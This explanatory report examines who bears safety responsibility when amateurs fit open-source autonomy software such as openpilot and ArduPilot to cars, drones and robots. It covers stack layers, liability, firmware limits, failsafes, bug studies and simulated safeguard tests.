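# Safety responsibility when non-experts build autonomous systems from open components

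## What does it mean to build an autonomous machine from open components?

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings and moves itself at least part of the time. Examples include a car that keeps its lane on the motorway, a drone that flies a planned route and a robot arm that sorts parts. Usually a manufacturer writes the software, chooses the hardware and sells the two together. But many programs for controlling such machines are open source, which means anyone can copy, change and run their published code. A person with no engineering training can download one of these programs, buy the hardware it needs and fit both to a machine at home.

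The central example is openpilot, a driver-assistance program from the American company comma.ai. Owners install it themselves in ordinary cars from Toyota, Hyundai, Ford and about two dozen other brands. US regulators have been investigating openpilot since September 2026 over five crashes that killed three people.

### The layers of an autonomy stack

The autonomy stack is the software that turns sensor readings into steering, braking, flight or arm movements. Engineers usually describe the path from sensing to movement in layers. Sensors such as cameras, radar, gyroscopes and satellite receivers produce raw readings. Perception turns the readings into a description of what is nearby, where it is and how it is moving. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Control converts the plan into commands, about a hundred times a second in openpilot, and the actuators (motors, brakes, steering gear)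 carry them out.

The Autoware Foundation, which maintains a stack for self-driving vehicles, adds two more layers. Localization uses a detailed map to work out the vehicle's exact position, and a vehicle interface translates general commands into commands a particular vehicle accepts. The interface matters a great deal to a self-builder because it connects code written for hundreds of models to one specific car.

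What a person downloads, buys and adds depends on the layer and on the machine:

| Layer | Owner of a car with openpilot | Builder of a drone with ArduPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Buys a windscreen device with cameras, satellite positioning and motion sensors; some cars supply their own radar | Buys an autopilot board and a satellite receiver; mounts and calibrates them |
| Perception | Downloads a neural network | Downloads the code that estimates position and tilt |
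| Planning | Downloads it; sets a cruising speed | Downloads it; draws a route in a ground-station program |
| Control | Downloads it; buys a wiring harness that carries the commands into the car | Downloads it; tunes the settings to the aircraft |
| Actuators | Has them already: the car's electric steering, throttle and brakes | Buys motors, propellers and a battery; wires them up |

Newer software does not always keep these layers apart. Until 2025, openpilot had a hand-written planner that worked out how to follow a path predicted by a neural network. According to comma.ai's 2026 release post *openpilot 0.11*, a trained network now turns the last two seconds of camera images into steering and acceleration. That network learned to drive inside a simulator that is itself a neural network, which the company trained on 2.5 million minutes of video from cars that use its devices. openpilot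 still predicts lane lines and road edges, but only for display, so an owner who checks that they look right on the screen is not checking what controls the steering.

Replacing a hand-written planner with a trained network also makes blame harder to assign, because a fault in the network may not be traceable to a particular line of code and the person who wrote it.

### The main projects

openpilot centres a car in its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. comma.ai publishes the code and sells the device on which it runs. By the company's own count, as of October 2026, more than 30,000 cars carried one of its devices, they had covered about 414 million miles, and the software worked with more than 350 car models. Some of those miles were probably ordinary manual driving: at an earlier point, with the total just past 100 million, comma.ai put the share that openpilot drove at 56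 percent.

openpilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, on a scale from 0 to 5 that the engineering body SAE International maintains. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the human driver must supervise at all times and take over at once when something goes wrong. Hands may leave the wheel in some of these systems. Eyes may not leave the road, and the person in the seat remains the driver throughout.

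Autoware and Apollo aim higher, at Level 4, where the vehicle needs no driver within a defined area or on a defined route. Autoware first came out in 2015. The non-profit behind it, the Autoware Foundation, dates from 2018, according to *Members Profile*, a directory kept by the automotive standards association ASAM. The foundation says Autoware is used by 500 companies, on 30 types of vehicle and in 20 countries, and it announced Autoware 2.0 in its *Newsroom* on 2 November 2026. The Chinese internet company Baidu owns Apollo and opened it to outside developers in 2017. Baidu now claims more than 260,000 developers and 240 partner organisations for Apollo. Both projects serve mainly companies and universities, which run them in shuttle buses, delivery vehicles, robotaxis and student racing cars. Few amateurs use either, so the two matter less to what follows.

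ArduPilot is open-source autopilot software for drones, developed since 2009 by volunteers and professionals around the world. By the project's own count, it runs in more than a million vehicles, including aeroplanes, helicopters, four-rotor drones, boats and submarines. Hobbyists are its largest group of users. Its main rival is PX4, which the Dronecode Foundation hosts under the Linux Foundation so that no single company controls it, according to Dronecode's *PX4 Autopilot* page. PX4 runs on more than 110 circuit boards from over 40 manufacturers, according to Dronecode's *2025 Annual Report*, and its users range from university laboratories to makers of military drones.

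Builders of other robots often start from ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System. Despite the name, it is a set of libraries and tools that let the separate programs on a robot exchange messages. Autoware runs on top of it. According to ROS's *Metrics* page, the maintainers do not track users, so the total number is unknown. Open Robotics' *2024 ROS Metrics Report* reported more than 1,250 companies known to use ROS.

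LeRobot, from the AI company Hugging Face, is much more accessible to beginners. It installs with a single command and works with the SO-101, a small arm with six joints that the company has advertised at €114. The owner guides the arm through a task, records the movements and trains a neural network on the recordings. Part of the machine's behaviour therefore comes from the owner, who may never have written code. LeRobot had 28,600 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2026, according to Star History's *huggingface/lerobot*. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest, and nobody knows how many arms are in use.

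These sizes are hard to compare because only the figures for openpilot and ArduPilot count machines, and both come from the projects themselves. Still, they show that self-installed autonomy is no longer a novelty on the road or in the air.

### Six parties

Several people and organisations have a hand in any such machine, or stand in its way. Six roles cover them:

- The upstream project is the people or company who publish and maintain the original code: comma.ai for openpilot, the developer community for ArduPilot. It can include businesses with products of their own. Engineers at Auterion, a company that sells drone hardware and software, made 39 percent of the contributions to PX4 in 2025.
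- The fork author maintains a modified copy, or fork, of somebody else's program. The authors of sunnypilot, an openpilot fork, change how the driving assistance engages, and promise to follow comma.ai's safety rules "as accurately as possible".
- The vendor is a business that sells a device or kit on which the open software runs.
- The integrator joins software and hardware into a working machine. In this report's cases that is usually the owner.
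- The operator is in charge of the machine while it runs, as the driver of a car or the remote pilot of a drone.
- The bystander is anyone whom the machine could hurt and who had no part in building or running it, such as a pedestrian or the driver of another car.

In mid-2026, openpilot had 10,898 forks on GitHub, according to Good First Issue's *commaai repositories*, a third-party index. Most of them probably never reach a car, because GitHub counts every copy, including those programmers make to suggest small corrections. It is unclear how many people drive with a fork.

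A role describes what someone does, and one person can fill several. For example, the owner of a 2021 Hyundai Sonata, a model that openpilot supports, could buy comma.ai's current device with a harness to match the car. The shop page *comma four* listed the device for $799 in early December 2026. It arrives without software that can control a car, so the buyer separately installs openpilot or one of its many community forks.

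Installation takes five steps and about 15 minutes, according to comma.ai's *comma four Setup Guide*. The owner pulls off the plastic trim behind the mirror, unplugs the car's own lane-keeping camera and connects the harness between the camera and the car. Then the owner sticks a mount to the windscreen with adhesive tape, plugs in the device and puts the trim back. openpilot's software corrects for the device's angle, but not for a device mounted too far to one side. comma.ai warns that a car with such a mount will not centre properly in its lane, so the quality of the steering depends partly on how carefully an amateur positions the mount.

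At that point the owner has acted as integrator, and on the first drive the same person becomes the operator. comma.ai is both upstream project and vendor, but it sells a device that cannot drive a car without software and gives the driving software away. If the owner picks sunnypilot instead, the roles also include a fork author whom the owner has never met or paid. An owner can even take on some of the upstream project's work. comma.ai tells people whose car is missing from its list, *openpilot supports 325+ vehicles*, that they can probably add it themselves if they have a modern car and some programming skills.

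The drone builder takes on more, because Hyundai's engineers designed the Sonata's brakes and steering to work together and nobody has done the same for a home-made drone. ArduPilot's developers make no hardware, so the hobbyist chooses a frame, motors, a battery, a radio and one of dozens of autopilot boards, perhaps each from a different shop, then installs the firmware, connects the parts and calibrates the sensors. The developers insist that newcomers read and follow the instructions for first-time setup and tuning, and they point people in a hurry to ready-to-fly vehicles. Those who go ahead are the integrator, operator and owner of a one-off aircraft, whose parts may come from half a dozen vendors who never saw them together.

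A carmaker that sells its own driver assistance can fill several roles at once. Tesla writes the software, chooses and positions the cameras, builds the car and sends out the updates, so it is the upstream project, vendor and integrator, and the customer is only the operator. Tesla even instructs whoever replaces a forward camera to fasten it with four bolts at a torque of 0.8 newton metres and then verify the camera's pitch. This doesn't prove that a carmaker's system is safer on the road, and carmakers buy many of their parts from suppliers. But one company has the job of making the parts work together, and an injured person or a regulator knows where to find it.

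### Two kinds of liability

Strict liability is one of the two main ways the law makes another person pay when a machine hurts someone. Whoever supplied a defective product must compensate for the harm the defect caused, even if they were not careless. If a drone motor leaves the factory with a cracked shaft and a propeller flies off into somebody's face, the victim has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. The rule applies mainly to manufacturers and, in many places, to sellers.

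Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. It can apply to anyone, including a hobbyist who skips calibrating a drone and then flies it over a crowd. The victim must prove what a reasonable person would have done in the same position, that the defendant did less, and that this failure caused the injury.

Neither strict liability nor negligence neatly fits machines that people build themselves. Strict liability assumes a product and a supplier, but a hobbyist who builds a drone for private use has supplied nothing to anyone, and the code was free. Negligence requires a standard of care, and it is hard to say what care a reasonable amateur would take when connecting a neural network to a family car.

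Each party can also say that someone else is responsible. comma.ai can cite licence terms that put the risk on the user, and the fact that it shipped the device without driving software. A fork author can say that the changes affected only one behaviour. The owner followed a 15-minute guide and had no way to test what a trained network would do at a junction it had never encountered. The pedestrian at that junction did not agree to any of this. Because each party did only part of the work, it is unclear who had to make sure the whole system was safe.

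## What safety measures come with the software, and what is left to the installer?

comma.ai has put a lot of engineering into openpilot's safety, and most of it exists so that an attentive driver can overrule the software. Much less of it helps when the software and the driver both miss a danger. Drone software has a harder problem, because a drone that stops acting falls out of the sky.

### openpilot's two requirements

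comma.ai sets two main requirements on its documentation page *Safety*. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by stepping on the brake or pressing the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. The company says it derived these requirements from a hazard analysis and a study of how each part could fail. It also calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe use.

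The first requirement used to be broader. In an older version, *openpilot Safety*, comma.ai promised that pressing either pedal would return control to the driver, but the current list omits the accelerator. In a blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai explained that the systems from General Motors and Tesla also stay engaged when the driver presses the accelerator. An owner therefore can't rely on that pedal to switch openpilot off.

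### The panda

A separate processor called the panda enforces both requirements. It sits between openpilot's main computer and the CAN bus, the network over which a car's control units exchange messages. The panda runs safety firmware, a small program that blocks commands outside fixed limits, whatever the main software asks for. comma.ai keeps the rules for each make of car in a code library called *opendbc*. They work roughly like this:

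1. When the panda powers up, it sends nothing to the car. openpilot first has to select the safety mode for that make.
2. A variable called "controls_allowed" records whether openpilot may drive. While it is off, the panda blocks openpilot's control commands.
3. The driver turns the variable on by switching on cruise control.
4. The brake pedal or the cancel button turns it off again.
5. While it is on, the panda still checks commands against the limits for that car and blocks those that exceed them.

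The details differ between cars. For Hyundai models, comma.ai's tests in *Source code for panda.tests.safety.hyundai_common* check that when the car signals that cruise control is on, openpilot can steer only if the driver also pressed a cruise button a moment earlier. This prevents openpilot from taking over the steering because of a stray signal.

The big advantage of this design is that the panda's rules, unlike a neural network, are simple enough to test thoroughly. If the network suddenly sends a command for full steering lock, the panda blocks it. comma.ai concludes in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the network, and it invites people to change the driving model as they like.

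That conclusion is true only in a narrow sense. The panda has no view of the road. It will pass a gentle steering command that takes the car into a barrier, because the command is within the limits, and it cannot make the car brake when openpilot fails to. comma.ai responds that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option", since the driver is there to act. But doing nothing is not safe if the driver is looking at a phone while the car approaches a stopped lorry. The design therefore makes the driver responsible for catching openpilot's perception errors, and the driver's attention becomes the most important assumption in the system.

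### How hard openpilot may steer and brake

comma.ai takes its limits from two international standards, ISO 11270 for lane keeping and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control. According to *Safety*, the steering limits mean that a car under maximum steering takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. If the acceleration is constant, the distance is half the acceleration times the time squared, so:

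acceleration = 2 × 1 m ÷ (0.9 s)² ≈ 2.5 m/s²

That is about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. In practice the sideways acceleration takes time to build up, so its peak would be somewhat higher.

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has about 0.95 metres to spare on each side. After a bad steering command at the limit, the driver has about 0.9 seconds before the wheels reach the line, and by then the car is moving sideways at about 2.2 metres per second. If the driver needs two seconds to look up and react, the car will have moved almost five metres sideways, more than a full lane. The limit therefore mainly protects drivers who are already watching the road with their hands close to the wheel.

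The code that accompanied version 0.9.7 of the openpilot docs limits the braking that openpilot can request from a Toyota to about 3.5 m/s². For General Motors cars, the code permits 4 m/s² to leave a margin on downhill slopes, but the planner should keep the average over two seconds within 3.5 m/s². comma.ai's current documentation gives no number for braking but cites the same standard, so the limit has probably not changed much.

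At 70 mph a car covers 31.3 metres per second. The distance it needs to stop is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

stopping distance = (31.3 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 3.5 m/s²) ≈ 140 m

The stop takes about nine seconds, and the 140 metres exclude any distance the car covers before the obstacle is noticed. A driver who brakes hard on a dry road, at perhaps 8 m/s², needs about 61 metres. If openpilot recognises a stopped vehicle at 100 metres and immediately brakes as hard as it is allowed to, the car still hits the vehicle at about 37 mph, unless the driver or the car's own emergency braking steps in.

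The limit is this low because openpilot may sometimes brake when there is no need, as comma.ai warns in its *Limitations*. A car that brakes at full force on a clear motorway could be hit from behind. A lower limit makes false braking less dangerous but also weakens the response to a real obstacle. comma.ai lists stationary vehicles in the same lane and moments that call for abrupt braking among the situations in which openpilot may not work as intended.

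Carmakers also limit how hard their cruise control can brake, so the limit is not a flaw peculiar to openpilot. Tesla warns Model 3 owners in *Limitations and Warnings* that the car's cruise control has limited braking capability and may brake unexpectedly. Dodge told owners of an older Durango that its cruise control did not react to stationary objects and used at most 25 percent of the vehicle's braking capacity.

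Factory-built cars usually have a backup in automatic emergency braking, a separate function that can brake much harder just before a collision. openpilot does not yet have its own, though one is among the longer-term plans for *opendbc*. According to comma.ai's *Integration with Stock Features*, openpilot "should preserve" the one that came with the car. Owners need more certainty than that wording gives, because on some older Toyota and General Motors cars, disconnecting a factory control unit so that openpilot could manage the speed also disabled emergency braking. The Hyundai tests include a message that keeps a factory unit switched off while openpilot controls the speed, so the installer has to find out what else that unit did.

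### Driver monitoring

Because openpilot relies on the driver's attention, it monitors the driver with a cabin-facing camera. It shows escalating warnings when the driver seems distracted, and a driver who ignores them may be temporarily locked out of openpilot.

Cameras seem to be the right tool for monitoring drivers. AAA (2022), the American motoring organisation, tested monitoring systems on a real highway with drivers who looked down or away from the road and kept their hands off the wheel. Systems that watched the driver directly worked significantly better than indirect ones, day and night. These were carmakers' systems, so the result supports the approach but is little evidence of how well comma.ai has implemented it. In *Limitations*, the company concedes that its monitoring cannot always detect a tired or inattentive driver, and that darkness, bright light or a partly hidden face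 can defeat it.

The monitoring runs on the main computer and the panda does not enforce it, so someone who edits the main software can weaken it without touching the safety firmware. comma.ai's rules for forks forbid this, but they are easier to get around than enforcement by a separate chip would be.

### How comma.ai tests the software

The safety firmware undergoes the strictest checks. Automated tools scan it for common programming errors and violations of MISRA C, a set of rules for writing critical software in C. Unit tests, which automatically check single functions, cover the safety rules for every supported car variant and must run every line of the safety code at least once.

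comma.ai also tests the tests. In mutation testing, a program plants small deliberate errors in the code and checks that the tests catch them. This used to take 45 minutes. According to *openpilot 0.11*, it now takes 30 seconds, and the company has also sped up the safety tests by trying only values near each limit. That seems reasonable for rules that mostly compare a number with a threshold, since a mistake is most likely to show at the threshold.

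Other tests use real hardware. According to *Welcome to panda*, comma.ai runs the firmware on all current versions of the panda and checks that they receive, send and forward messages correctly. Ten devices in a closet continuously replay recorded drives through the latest software, according to the project page *openpilot*. The company also runs tests in vehicles before every release, but it supports hundreds of models and can hardly drive them all each time.

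Unit-testing the firmware's limits is good practice, and better than one might expect from free software. But the tests can only show that the firmware enforces those limits, not that they suit a particular car with worn steering and a mount installed slightly crooked.

### Drones and other robots

For a car with a driver, the safe response to most faults is to stop sending commands. A drone has no equivalent safe response, so its software must choose an action, and the best one depends on what has gone wrong and what is below the drone.

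ArduPilot and PX4 both run arming checks that prevent the motors from starting if, for example, the compass is not calibrated. In the air they rely on failsafes, which are automatic responses to problems such as a lost radio signal or a low battery. By default, a drone running PX4 first holds its position to give the pilot time to intervene, according to *Glitch in the Sky* (2026). If the pilot does nothing, it takes a final action such as, in order of severity, returning to the launch point, landing, disarming the motors or terminating the flight. *RVDebloater* (2026) describes return-to-launch as usually ending with a landing in both programs. A geofence is a virtual boundary that can trigger the same kinds of action when the drone crosses it.

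These failsafes run inside the flight-control firmware, on the same chip, whereas openpilot's safety rules run on a separate processor. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes a self-check in ArduPilot that declares a fault if the main control loop stalls for more than two seconds with the motors running. If the stall lasts another second, ArduPilot shuts the motors down. A drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 45 metres in those three seconds before it loses power and falls.

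Many drone failsafes are settings that a home builder controls. *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV* (2023) lists those on one self-built drone. It was set to climb to 30 metres and fly home if it lost the radio controller, do nothing if it lost the data link, and only give a warning if the battery was low. Its geofence was off. Each of these settings may be sensible in some places, but a return at 30 metres that is fine over a field is dangerous near a 40-metre block of flats. The software can't distinguish the two locations unless the builder supplies that information.

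A safety feature that is only partly configured can be worse than none. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes an incident in which a drone reached a geofence for which nobody had set an action. The drone switched to a mode in which the pilot controls the throttle, and because the pilot had accidentally left the throttle slightly above neutral, it climbed rapidly and flew away. The software itself can also have faults that careful configuration doesn't prevent. PX4 checks a planned route against its no-fly zones, but *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) found that PX4 did not repeat the check when the operator added a zone later.

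ROS 2 offers less protection than either, because it only passes messages between programs. A builder can configure it to resend lost messages or report that a program has stopped sending them. It doesn't check whether a command is safe, and it won't stop a motor unless someone writes a program to do that.

*OpenPodcar2* (2026) describes a small self-driving research vehicle whose builders added safeguards outside ROS 2. The experimenter holds a trigger throughout every run, and letting go cuts the power directly in the hardware. A separate signal stops the vehicle if the ROS 2 network fails. The builders also kept the original vehicle's electromagnetic brake. They had to satisfy a British university's safety and ethics rules before driving near the public on campus, but those rules wouldn't apply to someone building a similar vehicle at home.

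### Safe under written assumptions

Car engineers have long dealt with parts whose makers do not know which vehicle they will go into. Their main safety standard, ISO 26262, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down assumptions about the future vehicle and develops the part to be safe if they hold. For example, the supplier might assume that the car reports a press of the brake pedal within a certain time. The integrator, normally a carmaker, then checks each assumption against the real vehicle.

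*Certify the Uncertified* (2022) quotes the standard as allowing the part to go into different vehicles if "the validity of its assumptions can be established during integration". If an assumption does not fit, someone must analyse the consequences before the part is installed. The paper applies this to Jailhouse, an open-source program that divides one computer among several tasks. It found no public record of how Jailhouse's developers had planned or designed it, so anyone certifying it would have to write that documentation from scratch. ISO 26262 admits outside software only if its developers followed the necessary safety standards, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that many open-source tools in self-driving research do not meet that condition.

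comma.ai says that it "observes" ISO 26262 guidelines, which is a weaker claim than certification. Still, its documentation contains many of the assumptions that an integrator would want: an alert driver, a supported car, a correctly mounted device, a clean camera. What is missing is an engineer on the other side. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that an auditor check whether the supplier thought about how its part would fit into the machine, and whether the manufacturer thought about where the machine would operate. When an owner installs openpilot at home, the second half of that check falls to someone who has probably never heard of it.

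ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a programming error. A neural network can overlook a stopped lorry without malfunctioning. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such performance limits, but comma.ai does not cite it in *Safety*.

### What the installer has to do

A professional integrator would start with a hazard analysis. According to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), engineers first identify what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle, then derive safety goals and turn them into requirements that guide the design and its tests.

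Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) did an analysis of this kind for an early version of openpilot in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*. They started with three types of accident and the hazards behind them: getting too close to the car ahead, stopping for no reason and leaving the lane. For each command, they asked what would happen if it was missing, unnecessary, badly timed or of the wrong length. Failing to brake is hazardous whenever the car is closing on the one ahead, and braking is hazardous when the gap is longer than the safe two to three seconds and is not shrinking. The 3.5 m/s² limit is meant to balance these two hazards. Three university researchers did this work, and they left out how the driver interacts with the system, which may be the most important part for a home installer.

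The remaining tasks vary in difficulty:

| Task | openpilot in a supported car | Self-built drone | Can a non-expert do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | comma.ai did one for the general design; the owner must consider this car, its drivers and its roads | The builder starts from nothing | Not properly, but anyone can read the known limits and avoid those situations |
| Calibration | Mount the device straight and in the middle | Calibrate compass, motion sensors and radio | Yes, with instructions |
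| Tuning | Whoever added the car model has usually done it | Adjust how strongly the motors respond to errors | Partly; poor tuning can go unnoticed in calm flight |
| Failsafe settings | Mostly fixed in the panda | Choose return height, geofence and response to signal loss | Yes, if the builder knows they exist |
| Tests in the actual machine | Check that the brake and cancel button disengage openpilot | Switch off the radio at low height, away from people | Simple faults yes, rare ones no |

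Tuning is the most deceptive of these because bad values can disable the failsafes. *RouthSearch* (2025) describes settings that caused return-to-launch to fail even though they were all within the range in ArduPilot's official documentation, so a hobbyist who had followed the manual would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Owners who go beyond the supported setup take on much more of the safety work. Someone who adds a new make of car to openpilot also has to write safety rules for it, and comma.ai does a final validation only for cars it decides to support. The release version of the firmware disables some permissive safety modes, including one that lets all messages through, but an owner can compile a version that enables them.

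A careful non-expert with a supported car and unmodified software can measure the position of the mount, try the brake and cancel button in an empty car park, and look up whether the car keeps its emergency braking. But they can't safely test how openpilot responds to a stopped lorry when driving at 70 mph, and they won't learn this from uneventful commutes, however many they make.

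## Which faults appear when the parts are put together?

The larger projects keep public records of the bugs that users and developers have found. Many of these bugs arise when general software is used on a particular machine, including almost a third of those in one study of openpilot. The owner usually can't see such a bug before it causes a problem, and sometimes the upstream project can't either.

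### Bugs in driving software

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) summarises an analysis of 235 openpilot bugs, which researchers picked out of 1,293 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and 694 issues (reports of problems). The interface with particular car models accounted for 31.48 percent of the bugs (about 74), and planning and control for 25.95 percent (about 61). Both figures are now out of date. openpilot worked with just over 120 car models at the end of 2021 and works with more than 350 today, and a trained network has since replaced the hand-written planner. The share of interface bugs could have risen because there are more car models to support, or fallen because there are more tests.

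In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) went through the fixes that Apollo and Autoware developers had accepted by mid-2019 and found 499 bugs. Two researchers independently worked out the cause and symptom of each. Flawed algorithms caused 139 bugs. Incorrect configuration, which covers mistakes in compiling, installing and setting up the software, caused 136.

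Half of the algorithm bugs (70) directly affected driving, for example by putting the vehicle in the wrong part of the lane, compared with only 5 of the configuration bugs. Most of the configuration bugs (79) prevented the software from compiling or installing, which is safe because the car never moves. The faults that give a self-builder the most trouble during installation are therefore probably not the main safety concern.

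It is much harder to tell how dangerous the bugs were. Developers explicitly described only 5 of the 499 as safety or security problems, although 140 affected driving. Another 53 made the software crash, and the reports rarely mentioned whether the vehicle would then stall, stop responding or keep accelerating.

*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) extended the record to November 2023 with 1,331 fixes from the same two projects, 993 from Autoware and 338 from Apollo. Repairs to path planning, data flow and configuration were among the most common, and some kinds of bug kept coming back. The researchers included only fixes that changed a single file, which makes each fix easier to classify but probably excludes many faults that arise between components. Autoware's higher total doesn't show that it has more bugs, because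 the researchers searched for words such as "fix" and "error", and the totals therefore depend partly on how developers label and divide up their work.

All these counts include only bugs that somebody reported and a developer fixed, so they miss mistakes made in setting up a single machine. If an owner sticks openpilot's mount too far to the left, for example, the code contains nothing to fix and the fault isn't counted. Bug counts therefore probably understate how often assembly goes wrong, by an unknown amount.

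### Bugs in drone autopilots

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, collected 569 fixed bugs from PX4 and ArduPilot and judged 168 of them to be specific to drones. The other 401 were types of bugs that occur in any software.

Some of the 168 bugs came from how two parts worked together, although each part looked fine alone. In one case, PX4 code converted a sensor's pressure reading before its temperature reading, but the sensor needs the temperature result to work out the pressure. The two lines of code share no variables, so a programmer would not expect their order to matter, and a developer learned that it did only from the chip's data sheet. In another case, PX4 allowed throttle values from −1 to 1 where a fixed-wing aircraft needs 0 to 1, and negative thrust would make the aircraft crash. A third bug paired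 the landing-detection software with the wrong type of aircraft, and the drone could not take off.

Hardware also seems to make bugs slower to fix. Of the 25 drone-specific PX4 bugs that took developers more than a week to fix, 22 were related to hardware. However, the researchers counted six of their eight causes as hardware-related, including wrong parameters and limits, so a high share was likely even if hardware doesn't slow fixes.

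Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Avis*, focused on sensor failures in flight. They reviewed 215 bugs that the same two projects resolved between 2016 and 2019. Mishandled sensor failures made up 20 percent of the bugs but 40 percent of those that caused a crash. In one ArduPilot example, the motion sensors fail while the drone is landing, less than two metres above the ground. The firmware responds by flying home using satellite positioning, which would be safe at a normal altitude but is too imprecise near the ground, and the drone crashes.

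The researchers then simulated sensor failures as a drone switched between activities, such as from flying to landing. They found 10 previously unreported bugs, two of which developers had confirmed by the time of publication. Taylor and colleagues point out that in practice developers wait for users to report such faults. The first person to encounter one is therefore likely to be flying the drone at the time.

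Faults can also arise between the autopilot and the ground-station program. PX4 and ArduPilot accept the same standard messages but interpret some of them differently. *Mission (Im)Possible* describes a PX4 command in which one field serves as both an exit flag and a target heading. A pilot who switches on the flag can accidentally make the drone turn to a particular heading before it moves on.

### Settings that are dangerous only in combination

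Settings within ArduPilot's recommended ranges can disable return-to-launch, and some combinations can make the flight unstable. In *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2021) searched for such combinations among 20 of the program's hundreds of parameters. A trained predictor screened 46,500 combinations and flagged 2,319 as suspicious. Simulation confirmed 2,036 of these as faulty, although every value was within its recommended range. In 968 cases the motors risked running at full power and still failing to hold the drone where it should be, and in 500 the drone strayed from its route. Only two cases ended in a simulated crash.

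The researchers confirmed 106 of the faulty combinations on real drones, which went off course or crashed. One drone left its planned route, and when the researchers switched it to landing mode by remote control, it could not stabilise itself and kept drifting. These numbers don't show how often hobbyists choose bad settings, because the researchers deliberately looked for bad ones.

Another 564 cases matter more for responsibility. ArduPilot's checks rejected these combinations of values on the ground and prevented take-off, but the program accepted the same values if someone sent them during flight. The upstream project should fix this, since a home builder would have no reason to know about it.

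The project could also narrow its recommended ranges. The strictest ranges that Han and colleagues present covered 28 of the combinations they had tested, of which one was unstable. The loosest covered 236, of which 133 were unstable. But strict ranges would rule out some of the unusual aircraft and demanding missions for which people choose ArduPilot.

### Bugs in the training data

openpilot's neural network can also learn mistakes from the data on which comma.ai trains it. In 2017, openpilot tended to steer slightly to the right. The company's engineers noticed this on their own drives but took months to find the main cause. The gyroscopes in the devices, which measure rotation, become less accurate as they warm up, and the phone software corrected the error only while the car stood still. Once the car set off, the device grew hotter and the error grew with it. All the devices erred in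 the same direction, so the recorded drives taught the network a path that was slightly off.

Owners complained about two later bugs before comma.ai understood them. In 2019, cars drifted out of clearly marked lanes in bright daylight, because the software that labelled the training data had marked sunlight on the bonnet as a lane line. In October 2020, cars crossed the inner line in long bends at night. Headlights shining on continuous lane lines had caused errors in the software that reconstructed the car's motion. comma.ai corrected the data and retrained the network in both cases.

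When comma.ai switched to another brand of phone, a correction it had written to keep the camera in focus during braking and acceleration blurred the image, because the new phones did not need it. The company also filled in the edges of camera images differently during training and in the car, which made the network perform worse. It made this mistake four times.

comma.ai has much better simulations and tests now, so many of these particular bugs would probably not reach owners today. But they show how unevenly information is distributed. A driver can feel that the car pulls to one side. Only the company that holds the training data can find out why.

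### Which safeguards helped when openpilot misread the road

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, studied what can still prevent an accident when an image on the road or on the car ahead deceives openpilot. They ran openpilot 0.9.7 in a driving simulator and added a copy of the panda's limits, an emergency braking system and a simulated driver who took 2.5 seconds to react. The car approached slower traffic at 50 mph in six situations, with 360 runs in the basic experiment. Without any safeguard, every run ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane.

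The table gives the share of accidents that each set of safeguards prevented:

| Safeguards | Wrong distance to the car ahead | Wrong steering | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and panda-style limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Emergency braking that shares openpilot's false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
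| Driver, limits and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The biggest difference is between the two kinds of emergency braking. The system prevented every accident that a wrong distance would have caused when it used its own sensor, but fewer than one in five when it used the data that had already misled openpilot. An owner therefore needs to check both that the car still has emergency braking after the installation and which sensors it uses. The carmaker knows which sensors these are, but the owner may have no practical way to find out.

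Steering errors were harder to stop because the car leaves its lane quickly. A driver who reacted within one second prevented 78 percent of these accidents, while one who needed 2.5 seconds prevented 48 percent.

Adding safeguards sometimes made outcomes worse. When both errors occurred together, the driver alone did better than the driver with the limits and emergency braking. The researchers attribute this to their decision to let emergency braking override the driver. That can't be the whole explanation, because the driver with only the limits did worst of the three, at 38 percent. Perhaps the simulated limits blocked some of the driver's own corrections. In a real car, the panda checks openpilot's commands and not the driver's steering or pedal inputs, so this result may not apply there.

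openpilot also had 12 accidents in 120 runs without any misleading image. Ten of them happened when the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop, a situation in which openpilot's modest braking limit leaves little room.

The simulated driver followed fixed rules and no real car was involved, so the percentages are poor estimates of real-road results. The advantage of an independent sensor is more likely to hold, since a braking system that receives the same false distance as openpilot is unlikely to detect the error.

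### Who can see a fault before use?

It seems fair to expect the most from whoever could easily have found a fault before anyone got hurt. By that measure, the owner is responsible for a crooked mount or a skipped calibration, because the instructions explain how to mount and calibrate the parts. It would be unreasonable to expect the owner to discover that two permitted settings conflict or that sunlight on a bonnet has spoiled the training data.

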